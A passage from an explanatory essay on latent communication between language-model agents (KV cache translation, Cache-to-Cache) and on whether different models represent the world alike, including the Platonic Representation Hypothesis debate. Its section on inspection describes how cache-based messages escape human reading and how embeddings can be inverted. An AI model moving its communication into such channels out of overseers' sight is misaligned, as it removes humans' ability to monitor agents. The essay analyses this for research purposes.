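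A scientist would probably do better, because researchers call a finding of no effect a "null result", but would still not know what the tool accepts as a proper test. It might require a thousand recorded sales or only ten. With ten, the tool could easily miss a real rise in prices, so the same code would be weak evidence that prices hadn't risen. A reader would have to check the tool's rules and how the agents use its results, and nothing in the words "clean null" suggests the need to check either.

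## Passing internal states instead of text

The agents in Emergence's towns exchanged strange text. In latent communication, agents instead exchange hidden states or KV caches, the kind of vectors that the word "neuralese" originally described.

The main motive is to avoid the language bottleneck. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that may be of no use to the receiver. A whole KV cache is far larger still. In the experiments of *See What I See, Know What I Think*, a message took up an estimated 27 to 30 megabytes as a KV cache and 3 to 4 kilobytes as text.

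The other motive is speed, because the receiver of a cache avoids both waiting for the sender to write a message and processing that message from the beginning.

### What to send, how to align it and how to merge it

Liu compares 18 methods by what the sender passes on, how that information lines up with the receiver's layers, and how the receiver merges it with its own processing.

The simplest thing to send is an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. A method called CIPHER sends a blend of embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the sender gave to each token. In the invoice example, the payment agent would receive a mixture of the embeddings for "Hold" and "Approve" in proportions of roughly 55 to 40, so the message would show how close the choice was. A hidden state adds information the sender has computed from the surrounding text. With a full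 KV cache, a compatible receiver can continue as if it had read the sender's text.

Copies of the same model represent text internally in the same way, but different models may not, and they may also have different numbers of layers or split text into tokens differently. Most methods therefore train an extra network to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use. The receiver can then put the translated cache in front of its own, add the two together, or replace its own.

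### Cache-to-Cache, step by step

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, developed one of the best-known methods. Both models first read the same question, and each builds its own KV cache. A network called a fuser then modifies the receiver's cache:

1. The program matches tokens. For each of the receiver's tokens, it finds how the sender would split the same characters, and picks the longest piece if there are several.
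2. It matches layers from the end, pairing the last layer of one model with the last layer of the other, and so on until the shallower model runs out.
3. At each matched layer, the fuser joins the two models' keys and values and projects them into the receiver's format.
4. It adjusts the strength of the result for each attention head, depending on the input.
5. A learned gate for each layer lets the result in or keeps it out.
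6. The program adds whatever passes the gate to the receiver's cache.

For layer n, with the gate written separately,

C′ₙ = Cₙ + gₙFₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

Here Cₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, Fₙ is the fuser, and gₙ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The receiver answers from C′. Fu and colleagues left both models' weights unchanged and trained only the fuser, on 500,000 samples of general instruction data.

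In the main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion weights. With Cache-to-Cache, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 6.4 to 14.2 percentage points higher than that of the individual models, and 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sender wrote to the receiver in text. Cache-to-Cache was about 2.5 times as fast as text on average. In one pairing, text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the sender to write its message. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

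The comparison with text is less favourable to caches than it looks. In the text condition, the sender was instructed to describe the essential background knowledge in one sentence without giving the answer. The cache had no such restriction, so it could convey which answer the sender favoured. Letting the sender write something like "probably B, because metals conduct heat" might have narrowed the gap.

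### Fusing two readings, or conveying something new

Cache-to-Cache is an example of fusing, because both models had read the question and the sender added its own interpretation of it. Conveying means passing on information that the receiver has never seen, such as the contents of an invoice that only the sender has read. Most delegation between agents involves some conveying.

Cache-to-Cache depends heavily on the receiver's own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a projection of the sender's cache, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, about what guessing would give. Adding the projection to the receiver's cache, without gates, gave 44.9%.

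*See What I See, Know What I Think* tests fusing and conveying with the same models. Its method first trains a translator to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the same text, then trains it further on the receiver's answers. For half of this second stage, the receiver is not given the question. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge) when Qwen3-8B sends to Qwen3-4B.

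| Channel | Mathematics, receiver sees question | Mathematics, receiver does not | Science, receiver sees question | Science, receiver does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated cache | 91.8% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 72.5% | 0.4% | 86.8% | 10.4% |
| Text | 89.4% | 28.0% | 91.0% | 23.7% |

Cache-to-Cache almost completely fails to convey a question the receiver hasn't seen, which it was not designed to do. The new translator does almost equally well whether or not the receiver sees the question, so its cache must carry the question. The low scores for text are weak evidence about the limits of language, because a sender could have copied out the question. Qwen3-4B answers 82.4% of the mathematics problems and 89.2% of the science questions correctly when it reads them itself.

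In another experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B, the receiver needed far less of the cache for fusing, when it could see the mathematics problem, than for conveying, when it could not. The cache has 288 groups of keys and values. When the receiver could see the problem, accuracy was still 88.4% with all but ten randomly chosen groups set to zero, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When it could not see the problem, accuracy stayed low even with the 150 groups ranked most important. It reached 83.4% with 250 groups and 88.0% with all of them.

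### From copies to unrelated models

Agents that are copies of the same model can pass internal states to each other without translating them. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes one such system, LatentMAS, in which agents reason in hidden states instead of words and the sender passes on its KV cache for every position at every layer.

Models of different sizes from one family can sometimes manage without a translator too. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, tested a method called CacheFuse on pairs of Qwen3 models that split text into the same tokens and have caches of the same shape. Both models read the question, and CacheFuse takes a weighted average of their caches:

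fused cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

When θ is 0, the receiver uses only its own cache, and when θ is 1, it uses only the sender's. These are the results on the science questions:

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Best blend | Sender's cache only | One-sentence text hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 87.0% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| 4B to 8B | 91.2% | 91.7% | 39.2% | 92.0% |
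| 1.7B to 0.6B | 52.7% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 59.4% |
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 73.9% | 74.7% | 23.7% | 70.3% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the 4B model can use the 8B model's raw cache, but neither of the smaller models can use the other's. Khare doesn't explain the difference. Models with separate random starting weights should have different axes, so the training of the 8B and 4B models may have been linked. The gains from blending are slightly inflated because Khare picked the best θ using the test questions. On another benchmark, OpenBookQA, the largest gain for the 8B-to-4B pair falls from 8.6 points to 6.4 with the θ that worked best on separate practice questions.

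If every pair of models needs its own translators, the number of translators grows quickly. Ten models would need 90, one for each direction between each pair. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each model one network that translates its cache into a shared space and another that translates out of it, so ten models would need 20. The experiments used small variants of Google's Gemma-2, with 100 to 400 million weights and a common vocabulary. One model read the opening of a text, and another had to predict the rest from the translated cache. This is conveying, because the second model never saw the opening.

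Two of these models differed only in their random starting weights. Loss is lower when a model predicts text better. The first model had a loss of 3.089 with its own cache, 4.941 with the second model's raw cache, and 3.090 when a linear map had translated that cache. A linear map can only rotate, stretch and mix the numbers. The larger translators reached 3.056, slightly better than with the model's own cache.

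The shared space also worked for a pair of models it had not been trained on. Dery and colleagues built it with three models and then added a fourth, training the fourth model's translators with only two of the original three. The fourth model could exchange caches with the remaining one with only a mild loss of quality. Soft prompts, learned vectors that act as instructions, could also be moved from one model to another through the space.

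Passing caches between models from different companies is a harder test. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) translated caches between Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 or 4 billion weights. The receiver got a passage as a translated cache and a question about it as text. Across the six pairings of different models, average accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions was 57.6%, or 95% of the receivers' accuracy when given the passages as text.

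That average includes some failures. When Gemma sent to Llama, accuracy on questions about medical research was 44.3%, compared with 71.7% when Llama read the text itself. Lee and colleagues trace failed translations to two competing problems, which they studied by moving a block of six translated layers up through a small GPT-2 model. Errors spread through many later layers if translation starts in an early layer, but few layers remain to correct them if it ends in a late one. The loss was lowest when the translated block was in the middle.

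They also report that earlier methods do badly on the same pairings, but these comparisons are hard to interpret. The shared-space method scored 0% in three of the six pairings. It also scored 0% when Llama or Qwen sent to a copy of itself, so the failures may be due to the researchers' version of the method rather than differences between models. For Cache-to-Cache, they used the projection variant, which had also failed in Fu and colleagues' own tests.

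*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence for each question between two models. A translator compresses both models' caches into a small memory, then uses it to compute a separate update for each position in the receiver's cache. Across all nine pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, this method scored 52.4 on average, compared with 48.9 for text. Text was better on only one of five datasets, by 0.27 points, but it took 6.8 times as long.

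### Whether the translator does the work

These results don't necessarily show that models from different companies process information in similar ways. A translator is itself a neural network, and training can teach it to improve the receiver's answers regardless of what the sender contributes. In Cache-to-Cache, the fuser has 478 million weights, compared with the receiver's 596 million.

Fu and colleagues ran two controls for this. In one, they gave the receiver ordinary further training on the same data, without a sender. In the other, they trained a fuser with a copy of the receiver as the sender. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

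| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver with further training, no sender | 41.5% |
| Fuser, with a copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |

The researchers take the last row as evidence that a different model contributes its own understanding. If so, it contributes little. A copy of the receiver provides about 9.5 of the 11 points gained, and using a different model adds only 1.5.

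A more direct control is to swap the message for one about another question. If accuracy hardly changes, the receiver wasn't using the message's content. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did this for five combinations of method and dataset. Accuracy changed by at most 0.60 points, even where communication had added 15.44 points over the receiver alone. In those cases the gain came from the trained interface, so the sender wasn't needed.

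Other channels do depend on content. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models, which form an answer by repeatedly revising a draft. Each question needed two facts, and each agent had one. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right four-vector message and 46.8% with a message from another example. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on the sender in their own method, which sends the keys and values that a model forms while drafting an answer. Accuracy rose from 46% to 78% when they increased the sender from 0.6 to 8 billion weights and kept the interface the same size.

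The dual-cache results need a swap test of this kind. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents, the Qwen receiver scored between 40.7 and 41.0 regardless of which model sent the cache. With text, its score ranged from 25.7 to 32.9, and Llama was the best sender. Perhaps all three caches preserved the missing paragraph equally well, and Llama was better at summarising it. Or the translator may have learned to improve the receiver's answers with little help from the sender. The main results of Liu and colleagues include neither swapped messages nor the receiver's score when working alone, so they do not show which explanation is right.

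Another warning sign is a receiver that does better with a translated cache than with the original text. In a three-agent HotpotQA test in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, the receiver gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time when two other agents sent it their documents as caches, but 36% of the time when it read all the documents itself. The translator had trained on about 20,000 examples of this task and the plain receiver had not, so the improvement may have come partly from the translator learning how to answer these questions.

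A successful translation shows that the sender's cache contains the information and that another network can recover it. The two models may still arrange the information differently, because a large enough translator can convert between very different arrangements. A simpler translator is less able to do this, so the linear map between Gemma-2 variants is better evidence of similar representations than a fuser with hundreds of millions of weights. It also fits earlier findings from stitching and relative representations. But the Gemma-2 variants had the same design and the same kind of training data, and the linear map between them was large, expanding the cache eightfold or more.

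Combining several controls would give a clearer answer. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses mismatched messages and notes two other checks from earlier work: replacing the message with random numbers that have the same overall statistics, and rotating its vectors, which changes their directions but preserves the distances between them. Researchers could also train the same translator on a sender with random weights. If the translator did nearly as well, the sender's training would have contributed little.

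Testing on unfamiliar tasks would also help, because a translator that has learned a general correspondence should not need training on each task. The evidence so far is mixed. When Mistral-7B sent questions that Qwen3-4B could not see, the translated cache beat text on the three benchmarks closest to the translator's training but did worse on the other three.

### What a person can inspect

An observer of a latent channel can record who sent a message, when, and how large it was. The gates in Cache-to-Cache also show which of the receiver's layers took in information from the sender, but not what that information was. Some positions in a cache correspond to tokens that the sender read, so an observer with the right records can look up the text. But *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* points out that positions from a model's latent reasoning steps exist only as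 vectors, with no corresponding tokens. The observer therefore can't look up any text for the part of the message that contains the sender's own reasoning.

The experiments on conveying suggest a way to read some of the rest. If Qwen3-4B can solve a problem it has only received as a cache, an inspector could send the same cache to their own model and ask it to write out the problem. This would need a translator between the sender and the inspector's model, and the resulting account might be wrong or incomplete, since Wenzel's conversions of internal states into text lost most of the original features. Anyone with a suitable translator might also recover much of what the sender had read, which weakens Fu and colleagues' suggestion that sending caches without the text could protect privacy.

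Agents in deployed systems seem to rely on text, and Liu and colleagues say they coordinate exclusively through natural language. A possible exception is a design for medical diagnosis in which hospitals' agents exchange compact blocks of cache without sharing patient records. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* calls it "a deployed analogue" of its own experiments. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic store and reuse caches, but Lee and colleagues note that this reuse stays within a single model. It saves the model from processing the same text twice and isn't a message to another system.

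Latent communication between companies is difficult in practice because it requires access to both models' internal states, which Agent2Agent assumes agents will not share. Liu also recommends text wherever people need to oversee the exchange or the agents belong to different organisations. A company that runs both models has the necessary access and could pass caches between them inside its own product. A customer who saw only the final text could not tell that it had done so.

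## Whether different models represent the world alike

Cache translation is limited evidence that two models are alike, because the translator may be making up for much of the difference between them. Researchers can compare the models more directly by leaving both unchanged, giving them the same items, and comparing how each arranges them. Representational similarity is how closely the two arrangements match. The raw numbers of different models don't match, so researchers compare relations within each model, such as which words lie close together.

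### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares whole arrangements. For each model, researchers subtract the average hidden state from every item's hidden state. They then make a table, K, of the similarity between every pair of items. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables:

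CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, adds up the results, and divides by the size of the tables. It equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged version of the other.

The mutual nearest neighbours measure ignores exact distances. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. They then average the results over all items.

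Suppose two models place five words on a line, and k is 2:

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 4 | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| car | 10 | 9 | lorry, wolf | lorry, dog | 0.5 |
| lorry | 12 | 11 | car, wolf | car, dog | 0.5 |

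The neighbour score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8, and CKA is 0.76. If model B placed both vehicles 90 units further from the animals, no item's neighbours would change, so the neighbour score would stay at 0.8. But CKA would rise to 0.94, because the gap between animals and vehicles would outweigh everything else.

A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Each word has only four possible neighbours, so two random picks would score 0.5 on average.

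### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. Their argument has four premises:

1. Pictures, text and other data are different records of the same world.
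2. Each task and each piece of data rules out some representations, so a model that must handle more of them has fewer left to choose from.
3. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it.
4. Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which keeps them from each settling on a complicated solution of their own.

The second premise implies only that the range of possible representations narrows, and the third assumes that a single best representation exists. The argument therefore makes convergence plausible but does not establish that models would converge on a single representation.

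Huh and colleagues also worked out what that endpoint would be for one idealised kind of model, which learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from those that don't. Up to a constant, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

This measure is the logarithm of how often a and b occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event had one picture and one caption, and no two events shared either, the frequencies would be the same for pictures as for captions, so a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same similarities. The assumption doesn't hold for real data, since many captions fit one picture. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture could hardly convey "I believe in the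 freedom of speech."

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tested its hypothesis on 78 vision models. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. The paper then compared vision models given Wikipedia images with language models given the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were most similar. More detailed captions also increased the agreement.

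But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16. With k at 10, the two models shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

### How chance can look like convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) cast doubt on part of the evidence that different models represent the world alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they showed that bigger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated.

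One cause is width, the number of values in a hidden state. For n items and hidden states of d numbers, the CKA of two unrelated representations is not zero but of the order of d/n. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average when the items are in random order:

chance CKA = √(p_A p_B) / (n − 1)

Here p_A and p_B are the effective numbers of dimensions the two layers use. With 1,001 items, two layers that each use 100 dimensions score 0.1 by chance, while two that each use 400 score 0.4. In the data Gröger and colleagues re-examined, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

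Depth has a similar effect. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers will match, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

The neighbour measure is much less sensitive to width. Its chance level for a single pair of layers is k/(n − 1) however wide the models are. For k = 10 and n = 1,001, that is 1%.

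Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling:

1. They compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. They shuffle the items in one model, so that "cat" in model A might be compared with "lorry" in model B, and repeat the whole search. They do this many times.
3. They find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. They convert the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

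Suppose a wide pair of models has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, while a narrow pair has a raw CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10. After calibration, the wide pair scores 0.17 and the narrow pair scores higher, at 0.22.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures of the whole arrangement similarly lost their trends, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker one, since two identical arrangements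 also have identical neighbours.

### Whether the correction goes too far

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The threshold follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, and the real similarity may be in a different pair. If the highest chance score grows faster than the raw score as models get bigger, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. They checked this in four families of language models by correlating CKA with model size:

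| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that it remains an open question whether whole arrangements converge. Their evidence is limited for OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1, which had only three sizes each.

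The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling every hidden state to the same length. Halfway through the model, the BLOOMZ trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. The neighbour trend remains after calibration, but it does not hold under every reasonable way of preparing the data.

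In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that local versus global is the wrong distinction. They linked each model's items into the tree with the shortest total length and counted how many links two models shared. Although the tree spans the whole arrangement, this overlap also grew with capability after calibration. When they required the lengths of the links to match too, the trend flattened. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure.

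### Broad categories and fine detail

If a sample of about a thousand images contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbour will be another car in both a vision model and a language model. With millions of images, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of sample size with one vision model and one language model. When the neighbour score compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, it fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection.

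As Shi and colleagues point out, keeping k fixed in a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances, so part of the fall occurs because the test is harder. The result still limits the conclusions that the original score can support. Vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when capability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, although the trend partly continues on older tests of language prediction.

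Most of this debate compares vision models with language models. For agents that write to each other, the comparison between language models matters more, and those models match much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families detailed descriptions of images, and checked whether the models ranked the distances between images of the same category in the same order. The rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Neighbour scores for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data also stayed at 0.35 to 0.62 in the collections of 1 million and 15 million items, though some of these pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA.

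Some of that agreement may come from the text rather than from anything the models learned. Almost any network could represent two descriptions similarly if they share many words. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. High scores between language models therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one, because shuffling also destroys the similarity that comes from shared words.

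### Why training might lead to the same place

The two tiny networks from He and colleagues gave the same output by different means, so a task alone doesn't determine what happens inside a network. For networks to end up alike, something in training would have to favour one solution. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found that this happens in a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix. They proved that when two such networks are trained, any layer of one ends up arranging the data in the same way as any layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive different transformations of the same data.

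The result is surprising because almost none of the optimal solutions are aligned. For example, suppose a network must multiply each of two inputs by 4 in two steps. It could multiply the first input by 1 and then 4, and the second by 4 and then 1. It could also multiply both inputs by 2 in each step. Both solutions give perfect answers, but their hidden states between the steps are arranged differently, because only the first solution has stretched one input four times as much as the other.

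Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. The randomness acts like a small extra penalty on solutions whose error is very sensitive to the weights:

effective loss = loss + η × average of ‖gradient‖²

Here η is the size of the training steps. If the two inputs in the toy case are equally variable and equally noisy, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared multipliers. For each input, multipliers of 1 and 4 give 1 + 16 = 17, while 2 and 2 give 4 + 4 = 8. Training therefore settles on 2 and 2, or a rotated version of that solution, and independently trained networks end up alike.

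In this model, convergence comes from a side effect of the training method, not from any of the pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed. The proof also assumes that the leftover errors are unrelated to the input, which need not hold in real networks. Shi and colleagues show how much the training method matters in another simple network, which compresses data and then reconstructs it. When they trained it in very small steps without a penalty on large weights, more data did not produce convergence. None of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 agreed with unlimited data. With the penalty, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples.

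Real networks may not need that penalty to agree on neighbours. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images without it, and all 96 pairs of runs agreed, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

### What models might be converging on

Researchers who accept that models are becoming more alike disagree about what the models share. Huh and colleagues think it is the statistics of events in the world. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), think it is a table of which objects have which attributes. In their account, a model represents a cat roughly as the sum of a direction for "animal", one for "furry" and one for "pet". Different models use different directions and give the attributes different weights, but a cat has the same attributes in all of them. A dog shares most of those attributes and a lorry shares few,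 so cats are closer to dogs than to lorries in every model, though the exact distances vary. This would explain why models match better on which objects are neighbours than on how far apart they are.

A test of the idea used sparse autoencoders to extract a small set of active features for each item. The features usually matched better across models than the hidden states they came from. Models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, which fits the idea that limited data adds noise to each model's representation. On this account, wider models also have room for attribute directions that interfere less with each other, so some of the extra similarity between wide models could be real.

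*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between models, because two models can learn the same spurious correlation. This is a fair objection to the name "Platonic", but it doesn't affect the measurements of similarity.

Two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*. In vision models, the evidence so far suggests that people can usually recognize what is most widely shared. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, described each of 162 models by 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other models. They showed people the images that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the images had in common. People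 found no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions that were most specific to one model, but in only 4% of the most widely shared ones. Most of the shared dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food. Nobody has shown that this holds for the more abstract distinctions a language model might use in messages to another agent.

### Translation as a test

If two models arrange things alike, converting one model's hidden states into the other's should be easy. But whether a conversion succeeds also depends on how flexible it is allowed to be. With 1,000 sentences and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear map can usually match any arrangement to any other, so a perfect fit on those sentences isn't evidence that the models arrange them alike. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis true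 or false without first specifying which differences between representations to ignore.

Stitching joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, often a linear one. If the combined model still works, the later layers can use what the early layers produce. Huh and colleagues describe how Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a vision model trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. The combined model performed well, especially when the join was in an early layer. The method assumes that the joining layer is too simple to perform the task on its own, and fitting that layer requires training examples.

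Relative representations, the anchor-word method of Moschella and colleagues, can connect two models without a joining layer. Huh and colleagues report that the method let the first half of a model trained on English work with the second half of one trained on French. The anchors must mean the same thing in both models, so someone has to supply matching examples. The method also assumes that the models agree on how similar items are, not just on which items are neighbours.

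In 2025 Jha, Zhang and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for matching examples. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings, which here means single lists of numbers that represent whole passages. It trains on a million passages from one embedding model and a million different passages from another. Small networks convert both kinds of embedding into a common space and back out again. Training rewards three things:

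- A second network cannot tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that goes to the other model's space and back returns to where it started.
- Passages that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

Translating between two models' representations without matched pairs is like lining up two maps that have no place names by comparing the pattern of towns. It can work only if the two patterns are alike, so success is stronger evidence of shared structure than a translator trained on matched pairs could provide.

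The table shows how often a translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates.

| Translation | Without vec2vec | With vec2vec, Wikipedia text | With vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella both build on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings match without translation. Their common origin probably gave them the same axes, so the other three rows are a better test. Jha and colleagues also report high cosine similarities between translated and correct embeddings, but these are less informative. From Granite to GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87, while a simpler method that almost never found the right passage scored 0.85.

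The method assumes that both models handle the same kind of data and were trained for the same purpose, and that the two sets of passages are broadly similar. The translators did worse on the medical records, since they had trained only on questions and Wikipedia passages. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a linear map is enough for translation. If that holds widely, it would be a stronger sign of similarity.

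Translation without pairs also creates a security risk. Someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into the space of a known model and recover some of the underlying text, without access to the model that produced the embeddings. Jha and colleagues extracted information from embeddings of company emails this way. An overseer might use the same approach to read vectors that agents exchange. But a hidden state or KV cache from the middle of a task is very different from the embedding of a finished passage, and vec2vec has not been applied to either.

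### The dull explanation: shared training data

Models may represent the world alike simply because they learned from the same material. Developers all draw heavily on the public internet, and Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories an expected result of overlapping data. Other findings fit this explanation. Agreement is higher for common words, which every model has seen many times, and Ziyin and Chuang cite earlier work in which models trained on completely unrelated data did not align at all.

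Neither finding distinguishes between the two explanations. Frequent words are also words that each model can learn to use accurately from its own data, and unrelated datasets have different subjects as well as different examples.

Some evidence suggests that models can represent the world alike without training on the same data. The models that Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together had trained on different image collections, and the models in the first three rows of the vec2vec table also had different training data. Mahner and colleagues found that differences in training data, architecture, objective and size did not explain which dimensions recurred across vision models. But all these collections contain photographs that people chose to take or text that people chose to write, so two models can train on separate collections and still learn the same human habits of selecting and describing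 things.

Shared data in this broader sense is therefore the simplest explanation for much of the similarity, and nothing so far rules it out. But random starting weights and the freedom between layers would allow models to arrange even identical data differently, as Shi and colleagues' compression network did, so training must also favour similar arrangements. A better test would be to train models on separate records of the same events, such as sensor readings and written reports, with little human selection in one of them. If the models' representations still matched in fine detail, the world itself would be the more likely cause.

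## Whether different models compute in the same way

Two models can arrange the same words similarly and still process them in different steps. To compare these steps, researchers look for features and circuits. An example of a feature is the one for Texas that Claude used to answer the question about Dallas. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the parts that led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

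Weak universality is the claim that different models learn the same kinds of algorithm for a given task. Strong universality also requires their internal representations to correspond, so that a simple conversion such as a rotation turns one model's features into the other's. Small networks that learn modular addition support the weak claim but count against the strong one, because they can follow the same algorithm even when no simple conversion relates their features.

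### Adding hours on a clock face

Modular addition starts again from zero when the sum reaches a fixed number n, as the hours do on a clock. If n is 12, then 9 + 5 gives 2, because 14 is 2 more than 12. A very small network can learn this task, which makes it practical to analyze how the network computes the answer.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount how Nanda and colleagues worked out the first known solution, in a transformer with one layer. The network places each number a on a circle:

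E(a) = (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

The frequency f is how many times the numbers go round the circle as they run from 0 to n. When f is 1 and n is 12, they sit where they do on a clock face. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which makes 420 degrees, or a full turn plus 60. That is the position of 2. The network gets there by multiplying the coordinates, as in the school identity

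cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

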